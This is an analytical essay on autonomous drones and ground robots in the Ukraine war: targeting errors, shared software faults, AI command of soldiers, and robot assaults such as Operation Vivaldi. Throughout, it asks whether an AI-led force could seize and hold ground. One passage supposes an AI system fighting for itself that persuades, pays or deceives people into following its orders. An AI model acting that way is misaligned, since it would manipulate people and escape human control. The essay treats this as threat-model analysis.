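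In most attacks a person still chose the target. CSIS found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and engage a target independently. But its examples date from 2024, when Ukraine's forces bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, half a percent of a total production of about two million. The finding no longer holds for the whole war, because of the self-targeting drone attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

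Ukraine now appears to use similar weapons on a larger scale. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) relays analysts' comments to the BBC about the Hornet, a drone that can identify and track targets after its crew launches it towards a chosen area. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence-intelligence company Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards an area more than 100 miles away. Software trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment then directs them to targets.

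Brown's account is independent of the manufacturer, but it describes what the weapon can do, not how often it succeeds. One expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks it is too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons. He expects an operator to guide the drone to the right area even if the drone then searches by itself. The two accounts mostly agree that people choose the area and the kind of target, and the software chooses the individual vehicle.

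Makers' claims go further, but they are not independent findings. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded Perennial Autonomy, which makes AI-enabled drones for Ukraine. He argues that the war has produced one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). The founder of Griselda, a system that analyses intercepted Russian messages, says that it replaces 99 percent of the human work of transcribing and interpreting them.

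Autonomy could let one person handle many machines, but there is little sign of this at the front. At least three people normally support one FPV attack. In the US Air Force's October test, one F-22 pilot directed one uncrewed jet. The researcher Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled and were not really cooperating with one another. He distinguished 10,000 drones that work together from 10,000 that each look for their own target and so might all attack the same truck.

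### Misidentified targets, decoys and unfamiliar conditions

A recognition system that classifies most objects correctly can still choose mostly wrong targets when few of the objects it examines are real targets. Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 objects, of which ten are enemy vehicles. It recognises 95 percent of the enemy vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of the other objects for enemy vehicles. It will flag nine or ten enemy vehicles and about 20 other objects, so about two thirds of its targets will be wrong.

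A person who sends an autonomous drone to a road used only by military trucks rules out most of the objects it could attack by mistake. This may be why autonomous targeting seems to have spread first among drones that attack supply routes. Mistakes are more serious in a city, where they may kill civilians, than in an empty part of the kill zone, where they only waste a drone. Civilian deaths are worst for a group trying to seize power, because it needs people to obey it afterwards.

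Errors can also cause a weapon to attack its own side. In 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The expert quoted by UNN worries that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians. A constant heading error of one degree would put the drone about 3.5 kilometres off course after 200 kilometres, unless it could correct its course, for example by comparing the ground with stored images.

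Decoys have always wasted ammunition, but deception can now target software directly. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) describes generative AI that produces false radar, heat and sound signatures intended for other machines' sensors. Software may be better than people at detecting some tricks, and CSIS reports that developers in Ukraine want their models to detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. The side that benefits will probably change from month to month.

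Scharre points out that AI systems also often do badly in conditions their training data did not cover. Snow, smoke or a new kind of armoured cage can make a familiar vehicle look strange. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that a drone's software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and does not understand the situation the way an operator does. A pilot who sees something odd can ask a colleague or turn back, but a drone without a link can do only what its software allows.

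### One fault in every machine

Robots that run identical software can all fail at once, a risk that a human army does not have in the same form. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. The force will lose an average of ten robots a day whether the failures are independent or share a single cause. If they are independent, it will almost never lose more than 20 in a day. If a single fault causes them all, there is a 1 percent chance each day that all 1,000 fail together, which could lose a battle in an afternoon.

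Civilian computers have already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which would hardly be possible with robots inside the kill zone.

An enemy can also cause a shared failure deliberately. General-purpose AI systems such as large language models are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, according to CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank where Scharre works. An AI system that guards a network is also a target, because an intruder who takes it over may gain access to everything it protects, according to ScienceBlog's account of the RAND report on four competitions in future warfare.

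An owner can reduce the danger by updating robots in batches, running different software on different units and keeping some machines off the network. These precautions also reduce the advantages of using robots, because updates arrive more slowly, coordination between units is harder, and the force can no longer copy a new tactic into every machine overnight.

### AI in command of people

Software may take over the work of commanders and staff before it replaces infantry. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue this in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, a reply to Scharre. In Scharre's model, a person directs the machines, like a centaur with a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke instead expect the minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body, with AI selecting the targets and setting the goals while people do the physical work.

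Their main reason is that AI has progressed faster at thinking than robots have at moving and handling things. Identifying targets from many sensors at once can be too much for people but is feasible for machines. Carrying shells, building defences and clearing a house still require people. They think drones make this difference harder to see, because flying involves few obstacles and no handling of objects. They point to Amazon's warehouses, where software directs workers to the items they need to fetch.

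The shift also doesn't require anyone to decide that AI should take command. People tend to trust an automated system too much when it has usually been right. If the system also has a better view of the battlefield than any one soldier, ignoring its advice becomes dangerous. Sparrow and Henschke think this advice will gradually become an order in practice.

*Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) argues that AI-enabled command systems move much of the thinking from staff to machines, rather than just speeding up existing procedures. In Ukraine, though, remote control has let ground robots take over some physical work, such as carrying supplies, before software could do the thinking.

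The chess analogy behind the centaur is also out of date. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* reports Scharre's point that a person and a program together play better chess than either does alone, but today's best programs are so strong that a human partner adds little. War is less orderly than chess, however, and Sparrow and Henschke accept that AI cannot direct operations well until simulations represent terrain, weapons and units much more accurately.

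An AI system fighting for itself could use minotaur command. If it could persuade, pay or deceive people into following its instructions, it would not need robots that can load a gun or clear a cellar. But its force would then depend on human obedience, which can also fail.

### Combat too fast for people

Scharre thinks combat could eventually become too fast for people to make the decisions. In his interview with Rodriguez, he notes that air-defence systems have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because people cannot react quickly enough to several incoming missiles. He expects this kind of machine combat to spread over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side respond to one another along a whole front. People might then change the general instructions, as a coach does from the touchline, but could not intervene in individual fights.

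He compares the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse before people understand why. Stock exchanges can halt trading for a while, but armies at war have no equivalent. Competition makes restraint harder, because a country that keeps people in charge of each decision may lose to one that does not.

A large attack could create this pressure even if each drone is slow. If an operator needs ten seconds to check and approve a target, and 1,000 drones find targets in the same minute, the army needs about 167 operators to keep up. An army with only 20 must delay most of the attacks or let the software decide.

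Faster decisions help less in taking ground, because soldiers, batteries and ground robots still take hours to cross the kill zone. Scharre himself expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, where logistics matters less. Machine speed is most valuable in air defence and in fights between drones, and much less valuable in searching cellars for soldiers.

### Why a very capable AI would still be uncertain

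RAND's analysts question whether enough computing power will make the battlefield transparent. According to ScienceBlog's summary, their "fog of war machines" would be AI systems that manage deception. Such a system could move decoys, create false radio traffic and time real movements for gaps in satellite coverage. It could even reveal some real units to confuse the enemy further.

To see through this, the other side must combine reports from many sensors and work out which ones refer to the same object. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, ways to match the reports. Adding ten decoys that look real to all three sensors raises the number to about 6 × 10³⁶. The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly in every large case.

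This mathematical point is weaker than it sounds, because positions and speeds rule out most of the matches and approximate methods often give good answers to NP-hard problems. RAND's other point is harder to rebut, because even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. If a real tank and a decoy produce the same readings, more computing power will not tell them apart, and the AI would have to send something to look more closely.

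Bad reports from its own side could also mislead an AI commander. Scharre told Rodriguez about VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system meant to predict an American surprise attack. KGB officers had incentives to supply reports, and much of what they supplied was worthless. Ukrainian units earn points for their strikes, which could tempt them to exaggerate, so an AI commander that relied on their strike reports would need some way to correct for this.

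For these reasons, Burdette and colleagues at RAND expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior commanders set the objective and local units decide how to achieve it. AI would make both levels more capable, but front-line units and headquarters would still know different things. The RAND team therefore says the US military should use AI for purposes including deception, mission command and cyber resilience, as well as mass.

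An AI system in a distant data centre could replace thousands of drone pilots, but its orders would travel over the same links as theirs. If a jammer cut the link to a drone, the drone would have only its small onboard computer. The robots might therefore behave intelligently only while connected, however capable the central AI was.

### Do attackers suffer more?

In Small Wars Journal, the researcher Peter Layton argues that robots favour the defence because a defender can install sensors and test its network years in advance, on ground it knows well. An attacker has to extend its network forward while the defender's jammers are already in place. The defender also has more data about the area for training its software.

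The nearly static front in Ukraine supports his conclusion better than his explanation. Scharre instead attributes the lack of movement to drones overhead, which detect any force that gathers for an assault. Scharre's explanation would hold even if both sides had perfect links.

Defenders suffer from jamming too. Jajcay's team lost almost a third of its sorties to jamming while Ukraine was mostly on the defensive. An advancing force can carry jammers on its vehicles, and a defender's drone must fly towards them. Layton's point about data also looks weaker than when he made it, because the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia carried stored images of the ground below it. An attacker can gather such images before it advances.

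Distance makes the bigger difference. Most front-line drone strikes land close to the front, so an attacker can support a short advance with pilots and antennas that stay behind its own lines. To advance 50 kilometres, it must bring relays, launch teams and spare radios through the kill zone and keep them working under fire. Layton's claim is therefore much stronger for an attempt to conquer a province than for an attack on the next trench.

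Autonomous weapons reduce this disadvantage because they can attack without a network. But a drone without a link cannot report that a bridge is down or a trench is empty, and its commander cannot redirect it. An attacker could destroy a great deal with such weapons and still not know where it was safe to advance.

### How much autonomy an AI-led offensive would need

An AI-led offensive does not require every machine to be fully autonomous. A central AI could steer many simple drones as long as its links worked. But if the opposing army jammed those links, enough machines would have to keep pursuing the objective after losing contact. They would need to find another route, tell friend from enemy, give up a target that no longer mattered and coordinate with nearby machines.

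| Task | Combat use by late 2026 | What an AI-led offensive would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to an area without satellite signals or a link | Yes, on some drones | Reliable navigation over changed ground and in bad weather |
| Choose a target within that area | Yes, mainly vehicles and fixed objects | Known error rates, and the ability to find hidden soldiers |
| Cooperate with other machines | Little evidence at scale | Groups that share out targets and adapt after losses |
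| Move and fight on the ground | Yes, but people steer most robots | Movement through rubble, mud and buildings without a driver |
| Choose objectives and redirect the force | People decide, with help from software | Sound decisions from false, late and missing reports |

Aerial drones are quickly becoming more autonomous. In 2024 Scharre described the developer of the simple terminal guidance he saw in Ukraine as "essentially a guy in his garage". Two years later, drones were choosing individual targets within an area that people had assigned. Scharre's estimate that large-scale machine warfare is several decades away may be too long for drones that attack vehicles and other visible targets.

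The capabilities in the last two rows of the table are much further off. People still drive most ground robots, and no army has let software decide where to attack, when to commit its reserves or when to stop. For now, an enemy that cut the links of a mostly robotic force would still face many dangerous drones, but hardly any machines that could continue the offensive on their own.

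## Taking and holding ground with robots

Drones can kill soldiers in a trench, but an attacker controls the trench only after removing the last defenders and keeping new ones out. Small aerial drones run out of battery too soon to do this alone, so Ukraine has tried using ground robots in place of infantry since at least December 2024. Most accounts of these robot attacks come from the units that carried them out, which have good reason to publicize their successes and not their failures.

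### The first robot attacks

In early December 2024 the Khartia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without sending infantry forward. According to the brigade's own account in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* (2024), dozens of machines took part, including robots that laid or cleared mines, explosive robots and mobile gun turrets, with scout, FPV and heavy bomber drones overhead. Dispersed crews steered them all from a second line. In the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (2024), the brigade's spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtyarov, claimed the attack succeeded but did not say when it took place.

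It is unclear whether the robots took any ground. Dehtyarov said the aims were to see how the Russians would react and to prepare for a later advance by the brigade's troops. But HuffPost Greece's *Ρομπότ στο μέτωπο* (2026), a summary of a New Scientist article, reports that the attack captured a Russian position. Two robots got stuck on the way, although planners had carefully mapped the area to avoid obstacles. The brigade's figure of 140 to 150 Russians killed or wounded covers all its operations since the start of that December, so it doesn't measure what the robots achieved.

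The clearest capture came in summer 2025, when two Russians surrendered to Mykola Zinkevych's unit in the Kharkiv region. Ukraine had already lost soldiers trying to storm their trench. According to Deccan Herald, a drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way for several small robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. One robot exploded at the position while the others waited nearby. The Russians then held up a piece of cardboard offering to surrender, and drones guided them to Ukrainian lines.

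Zinkevych told CNN that his unit took the position "without a single shot being fired", which can only refer to gunfire. Kottasová and colleagues say his claim that this was the first such capture in history is hard to corroborate. In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that robots and drones had taken an enemy position on their own, and Forecast International's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (2026) calls this the first recorded case of the war. Zelenskyy was apparently describing the assault by Zinkevych's unit the previous summer, not a second capture.

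Zinkevych's unit also claims the longest defence by a robot. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, that defended a contested road junction for 45 days in summer 2025. Drones watched the area continuously and alerted the remote operator to movements, and the operator aimed and fired the gun. In *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026), Zinkevych says no soldiers were at the position. The robot went back to its operators every 48 hours for maintenance and ammunition.

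At that rate the robot made about 22 trips, and something else, presumably drones or a second robot, had to cover the junction each time. The result would also be more impressive if strong Russian groups attacked repeatedly than if a few pairs of soldiers tried to slip past, and nobody outside the unit has confirmed which happened. The robot and the drones together kept the Russians from using the junction, which is a form of holding ground, but an open junction is much easier to watch than a town.

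In February 2026, robots attacked a school in Kupiansk that Russian soldiers had occupied. Aerial drones could not enter it because it had thick walls and the soldiers had hung nets over every window. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach of the Khartia Corps told Deccan Herald that his robots set out at night in a snowstorm, which hid them from Russian drones, while their drivers sat in a city far from the front. One robot fired rockets to force the Russians away from the windows. Two others then exploded in or beside the building and set off the ammunition stored there. The school collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside. One crawled out, and an explosive drone killed him.

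This attack destroyed the school, which avoided the need to search it. An army can do that in an abandoned city, but a faction trying to seize a capital could hardly destroy the ministries and television studios it wants to use, or blocks of flats full of people whose obedience it needs.

### What robots did in Operation Vivaldi

Ukraine's most ambitious offensive with robots was Operation Vivaldi, in which the Third Army Corps pushed back Russian forces around Lyman, in the Donetsk region. ABC Color's *Ucrania dice haber recuperado 176 kilómetros cuadrados de territorio* (2026) reports that the operation began secretly in May 2026. When it ended in mid-October, the corps said it had retaken 277 square kilometres.

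Independent mapping broadly supports the claim. The corps reported gaining 101 square kilometres in the last of the operation's four stages, and DeepState, a Ukrainian project that maps the front from open sources, recorded 88 in one day of that stage, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Forces complete 4th stage of Vivaldi operation in northern Donetsk region*. The whole gain was less than 0.2 percent of the land Russia occupies in Ukraine.

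Ground robots went ahead of the infantry. The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi*, a Reuters report, describes remotely controlled vehicles that fired machine guns and grenade launchers at Russian positions, cleared mines or blew themselves up. The corps also turned BTR-60s, old Soviet troop carriers, into large remote-controlled bombs to attack fortifications. At least once, bomber drones carried explosive robots behind Russian lines. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) puts the distance at ten kilometres, much farther than such a robot would be likely to get by driving through the kill zone.

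RealClearDefense reports that robots also delivered 3,300 tons of cargo in the operation and carried out about 15,700 missions in all, an average of 210 kilograms per mission. A supply robot carries 200 to 600 kilograms, according to TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'*, so deliveries must have made up at least a third of the missions and possibly nearly all of them.

Soldiers occupied the ground. Some troops first hunted down the infiltrators behind Ukrainian lines, then small teams of others crossed the kill zone, regrouped and drove the Russians out. UA.News' *Ukraine Reclaimed Another 101 km² of Territory During Operation Vivaldi* lists four brigades, border guards and several special-forces units among the forces involved.

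The infantry could advance largely because Ukraine had first weakened Russia's drones in the area. It jammed them, shot down scout drones and attacked the pilots, and it used a feint to draw the defenders to the wrong place. The Institute for the Study of War noted that Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached heavy fortifications without coming under drone attack (Zoria 2026, *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*). This suggests that the robots also crossed unusually safe ground.

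Casualties give the best idea of how much fighting soldiers still did. In Censor.NET's *Third Army Corps completes Operation "Vivaldi"* (2026), Andrii Biletskyi, who commanded the corps for most of the operation, said more than 8,000 Russians were killed or wounded, and one seventh as many Ukrainians. This implies more than 1,100 Ukrainian casualties, or about four for every square kilometre retaken. Reuters could not verify the comparison, and a commander is more likely to understate his own losses than to exaggerate them.

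The operation would also be hard to repeat elsewhere. The Third Corps is one of Ukraine's best formations, and the analyst Rob Lee told Reuters that it attacked in an area with fewer drones than some other parts of the front. He thought the months of fighting showed "how difficult it is to do offensive operations".

### The attack by 28 robots near Lyman

About two weeks after Vivaldi ended, the same corps apparently tried to attack with robots alone. Russian sources claim that 28 ground robots advanced on Russian positions near Lyman in late October 2026 and that drones destroyed them all. This would be one of the largest robot attacks on record and the best available test of whether ground robots can reach a prepared enemy.

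Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the story to a Russian blogger, Yuri Podolyaka, who had posted footage by November 1, and to a Russian military channel that described the robots four days later. Eighteen reportedly carried two AT4s each, which are single-shot anti-tank weapons that soldiers normally fire from the shoulder. Two more had Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives that would detonate along with the vehicle. According to the channel, Russian scouts saw the robots coming, and FPV drones and drones that drop munitions attacked them.

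Accounts differ on the date and place. A Ukrainian website dates the attack to October 28. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, the military journalist Axe (2026) dates it to October 30 or shortly before and places it near the village of Druzheliubivka. Podolyaka names the 3rd Motor Rifle Division as the Russian unit involved, while the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal names the 144th. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by November 6.

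The video shows drones hitting robots on the way to the Russian positions, so an attack of this kind very likely took place and at least partly failed. Axe says the video doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to fire, and the figure of 28 and the claim that none survived come from the Russian side. He therefore goes too far in calling this the largest "confirmed" attack by ground robots in the war.

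By a rough calculation, the defenders would need about 22 FPV teams to stop 28 robots crossing 5 kilometres of open ground at 6 kilometres an hour, the speed of the Droid that guarded the junction. The crossing would take 50 minutes, enough for each team to make three attacks at Jajcay's 15 minutes per sortie. If 43 percent of sorties hit, as his did, and one hit stops a robot, stopping all 28 would take about 65 sorties. At 20 kilometres an hour the crossing would take 15 minutes, so each team could attack only once and the defenders would need about 65 teams. Fast robots in large numbers might therefore overwhelm a defence that stops slow ones, provided they don't get stuck or hit mines.

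Even a successful crossing would have left few robots able to hold the position. The 18 machines with AT4s had 36 shots between them, and the eight explosive robots could each attack only once. Once those were used up, only two robots would still have had working weapons, and both would soon have needed ammunition.

Air support may explain why robots did better in Vivaldi. El Balad's *أوكرانيا تهاجم الخطوط الروسية بـ28 روبوتا أرضيا في أكبر اشتباك موثق* reports a Russian claim that the 28 robots had no air cover, though Defence24 treats the role of Ukrainian drones and infantry as an open question. If the claim is true, the attack shows how vulnerable ground robots are when nobody has suppressed the enemy's drones first. An opponent without drones would have found these robots much harder to stop.

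Axe thinks the next 28 robots may get through, because Ukraine builds them cheaply and in large numbers. That is possible, but 65 FPV sorties cost only about as much as one ground robot. Repeating the same attack would therefore favour the defender unless the robots became faster, better protected or much cheaper.

Russian bloggers treated the attack as a warning even while claiming victory, according to Oboz.UA. Russia also has armed robots, and used tracked ones with grenade launchers near Avdiivka in March 2024. The Ukrainian magazine Focus reports no confirmed case of a Russian attack with dozens of robots at once.

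### Most missions are supply runs

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the 7,511 completed in January. The great majority were simple supply runs, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units earn points for each successful mission, so the total probably omits many robots that never arrived and can't be used to calculate a loss rate.

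Combat accounts for 2 percent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade. If that share held across the army, robots carried out about 630 combat missions in October. The true number could be lower, since few brigades have a robot unit as experienced in attacks as Zinkevych's.

Deccan Herald's figure of more than 9,000 armed missions in March very probably counts missions of every kind, as DELTA's figure does. Zelenskyy gave a total of more than 22,000 robot missions for roughly the first three months of 2026, and about 9,000 in March fits that total if it includes all missions. If it covered only armed missions, thousands of supply runs would have to be added to the March count.

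The leading strike unit's record supports the same conclusion. Tucha (2026) reports in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* that in nine months Zinkevych's unit carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations, 103 sabotage missions and over 400 strikes. Even if none of these overlap, they total about 60 a month. Ukraine would have needed about 140 equally active units to reach 9,000 a month.

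Zinkevych's unit also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but this is a count of soldiers it did not have to send. He says destroying a dugout can take up to eight soldiers, and his unit sends two explosive robots instead. Most of those soldiers would presumably have survived, so the number of deaths avoided must be much smaller. Even at eight soldiers per mission, reaching 6,000 would take 750 missions, more than the unit lists for those nine months.

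### What soldiers still do

Robots can shoot into a trench or blow up a dugout, but they can't clear either one the way an infantry team does. The deputy commander of Zinkevych's unit, call sign Bar, says so in Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, and adds that physical obstacles are a problem for them. A team clearing a house has to open doors, climb stairs, look behind furniture and decide whether the person in the cellar is a soldier or a resident. Aerial drones are of limited help with this. *Inside Operation Vivaldi* (Delyurman, 2026) describes live drone footage of two men who ran between ruined apartment buildings and then disappeared into a basement.

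Soldiers also deal with prisoners. The two Russians who surrendered in 2025 could walk and were willing to follow a drone. A robot could not have searched them for grenades, treated their wounds at the position or carried them if they had refused to follow. Ukraine took about 270 prisoners during Vivaldi, by Biletskyi's count. Bar told Reuters in September that at least two Russians had surrendered to his unit's robots, so infantry probably took most of the others.

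A soldier can often fix small problems on the spot, such as a jammed gun or a blocked path. A robot with a thrown track usually has to wait in view of enemy drones for another machine or a mechanic. Infantry can also climb, jump and wade through terrain that stops wheels and tracks, according to RAND's article on the captured Russian position.

| | Soldier on foot | Ground robot in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
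| Speed | Walking pace, but up to four hours per kilometre when hiding from drones | About 6 km/h for the armed Droid |
| Load | About 20 kg | 200 to 600 kg for supply robots |
| Time in position | Weeks, with food and water | About 24 hours for most; 45 days claimed for one |
| Obstacles | Climbs stairs, walls and rubble | Often stops or gets stuck |
| Buildings | Searches rooms and cellars | Fires into them or destroys them |

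The speeds in the table make robots look better than they are. Soldiers are slow because they keep stopping to hide, which keeps many of them alive. A robot covers the distance in ten minutes but can rarely get out of sight in time. But it can take risks that no commander would ask a soldier to take.

Robots also do not last long under attack. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, reports that ground robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, so the chance of losing a robot on any one mission has risen from about 7 or 8 percent to between 25 and 33 percent. TechRadar gives a lower loss rate of 10 to 15 percent, and many of those robots return to service after repairs. The rates probably differ because some areas are more dangerous than others.

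A soldier can stay in a cellar for weeks with little more than food, water and warmth. A parked robot can save power by switching off most of its systems, but someone still has to watch for the enemy and decide when to wake it. The 45-day defence worked because drones and people kept watch and made those decisions around the clock. Oleg Fedoryshyn of DevDroid, which makes such robots, points out in TechRadar's article that operators 50 kilometres away can work in shifts. This is an advantage over infantry, who stay in danger even while they sleep.

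### Legged and humanoid robots

Legs could remove one of the robots' main weaknesses, their difficulty moving through buildings, because stairs, doorways and cellars are built for people. Armies have tested four-legged robots mostly as scouts. In May 2024 Chinese troops showed one carrying a rifle during an exercise in Cambodia, and later that year the US Army tested a similar machine with an AI-assisted gun in Saudi Arabia. These demonstrations show that a robot dog can carry and fire a weapon, but not that it can clear a house while someone inside is trying to destroy it.

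Battery life is also much shorter than infantry tasks require. Spot, a widely used robot dog from the American company Boston Dynamics, runs for about 90 minutes in its standard version and carries up to 14 kilograms. The Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid popular with researchers, runs for about two hours, so it would need a dozen battery changes to keep moving for a full day. Either machine could last longer by staying still, but a cheaper robot on tracks could then do nearly everything it does.

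Humanoids are further from combat than robot dogs. The Phantom MK-1 is being tested in Ukraine, but nobody has shown it taking or holding a position. A humanoid must not only walk well but also use its hands reliably in dust and darkness, which is harder. Humanoids may improve quickly, since developers can copy a new skill from one robot to all the others. A humanoid that could open doors, change batteries and drag a stuck vehicle out of the mud would help a robot force even if it never fired a gun.

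American exercises have used robots much as Ukraine does, with infantry close behind. In March 2024, during the Project Convergence exercise in the Mojave Desert, the US Army sent drones and ground robots, including robot dogs, into a mock town ahead of its soldiers. Robot Today's *Preparing for the future fight* reports that a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division has since used robots to breach obstacles at an army training centre. Such exercises test whether robots can make the first, most dangerous contact with an enemy. They are weaker evidence about whether robots would survive combat, because nobody fires live weapons at them.

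### Can robots replace infantry?

Several experts share Robert Tollast's doubt that robots can hold ground without infantry. Kirichenko, a researcher at the Henry Jackson Society, argues that clearing and holding terrain still takes soldiers when small Russian groups slip into a town. A staff officer of the brigade that attacked at Lyptsi told UNITED24 Media that "war is always about people". Valerii Zaluzhnyi, former commander of Ukraine's armed forces, accepts that robots already reduce casualties but says current technology cannot replace people on a large scale.

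The opposing view is that robots already do part of the infantry's work. Biletskyi told Reuters that infantry now perform only 10 percent of the tasks they did before drones became a constant threat. The corps aims to replace a third of its infantry in 2026, and HuffPost Greece reports that he hopes robots will eventually make up 80 percent of Ukraine's fighting force. Biletskyi has an interest in promoting a programme he helped to create. But robots already carry ammunition to the front, and soldiers would have to take over that work if the robots stopped.

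The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both still see a role for infantry. Zinkevych himself expects infantry to become a smaller, specialised force for tasks that robots cannot do. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, Ryan (2026) writes that Vivaldi added robots to combined arms (the cooperation of infantry, armour, artillery and other branches) but did not fully replace it. Even Biletskyi publicly congratulated his infantry after the third stage.

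On a front where a dozen soldiers watch several kilometres and drones do most of the killing, sensors and a few armed robots could plausibly replace many of the soldiers holding it. HuffPost Greece quotes a Ukrainian soldier who says that observers are there only because old generals insist on boots on the ground. The case for infantry is much stronger in a town full of cellars, where the enemy can get close without being seen from above.

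An AI-led force would probably find defence easier to automate than attack. A robot guarding a junction needs to detect people, decide whether they are enemies and fire, all on familiar ground. An attacking robot has to cross unfamiliar terrain, find a way into a position and recognise when the defenders have given up. Zinkevych doubts that even defence can safely be left to AI, which might mistake friends for enemies or malfunction. People steered the robots in all of these attacks, so the attacks don't show whether software could.

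### What would match an infantry company

An infantry company usually has 100 to 150 soldiers. A robot unit would have a good claim to match one if it could repeatedly do the following against an enemy with working drones and jammers:

- Take a defended position that includes trenches and buildings, about as often as a company with the same artillery and drone support.
- Find everyone inside, accept surrenders and avoid having to demolish every building.
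- Hold the position for several weeks against counterattacks, including at night and in bad weather.
- Do all this with fewer human casualties and no more people, counting pilots, drivers and mechanics.

If each of the 28 robots near Lyman had its own driver, the attack needed about as many people as an infantry platoon, even before counting the drone pilots and mechanics. Those people were much safer than infantry, which may be reason enough to use robots. But an army that is short of soldiers gains less from robots if each one needs its own driver.

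The record also has to include failures. If a robot unit succeeds in 10 of 20 comparable attacks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent, and a handful of successes chosen for publication are even weaker evidence. An army could collect better evidence in peacetime by having a robot unit and an infantry company each attack the same village 20 times against opponents with drones, while umpires record every result.

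## Powering, repairing and replacing the robots

In some of the most dangerous parts of the Ukrainian front, a ground robot lasts two to four missions. To stay in the field, a robot force needs a constant supply of charged, repaired and new machines. It also needs people at every stage, and some Ukrainian units already find people scarcer than robots.

### From the factory to the front

Ukraine built its ground-robot industry almost from nothing after 2022, and the industry now has more than 280 companies, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms*. Korshak's *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots* describes a visit to a robot factory, apparently around the end of 2025. The factory upgraded its design with every batch. Operators phoned or texted the engineers about faults, and a corrected version reached the front in a week or two.

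Crews tow the robots towards the front on trailers and usually charge them overnight, from generators or from the power grid farther back. An unloaded robot can travel about 80 kilometres in ideal conditions, and the fastest ones reach about 10 kilometres an hour. Cargo shortens the range, and extra batteries extend it only until their added weight cancels the gain. A robot that charges overnight and has no spare battery can work for only about half of each day. A unit that wants 50 robots running day and night therefore needs nearly 100 robots, or 50 spare sets of batteries.

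Korshak compares sending out a robot to launching a fighter jet. A mission involves an operator, intelligence staff, a mechanic, a trailer driver, guards and a commander who coordinates the robot with drones, artillery and infantry. The brigade he visited had "dozens, but not hundreds" of ground robots, and he guessed that 200 to 250 people ran and maintained them. That is roughly 2 to 10 people per robot. At the same rate, a force of 100,000 robots would need between 200,000 and a million people. The battalion's commander said he had more robots than people to operate them.

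Aerial drones need ground transport too. Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas* reports that FPV drone crews set out almost a day before their shift, load their equipment onto a small ground robot and walk 5 to 12 kilometres beside it. Ground robots need aerial drones to check the route ahead, so a shortage of either can stop both.

Repairs are difficult because the machines break down in places where mechanics can't safely go. Ukraine's 93rd Brigade has fitted some robots with towing gear and forks to bring back broken robots and fallen drones, which supply spare parts even when they are beyond repair. A commander quoted by Euromaidan Press said that units use about 150 models, many of them unsuitable for the front. Each extra model adds to the kinds of spare part a workshop has to keep. Wet black soil also clogs wheels and tracks, and slow journeys add to the wear. In March 2026 a robot sent to fetch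 a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to travel about 12 kilometres each way, Bidochko reports.

The Droid that guarded a road junction for 45 days went back every 48 hours, according to Kirichenko, but The Insider reports that its operators sent it out each morning and brought it back each evening. If so, it did not guard the junction at night.

### Price and working life

Estimates of the price of a Ukrainian ground robot range from about $5,000 to $25,000, partly because they describe different machines. A blog post on Oboz.UA gives $5,000 to $6,000 for a basic model and up to $20,000 for one with a Starlink terminal, digital communications and batteries. Korshak heard $25,000 for an unarmed base model. In Novyny.LIVE's *$10K Ukrainian combat robots outperform $400K Western systems*, Mykola Zinkevych, under his call sign "Makar", put the price at $10,000, compared with $400,000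 for Western systems.

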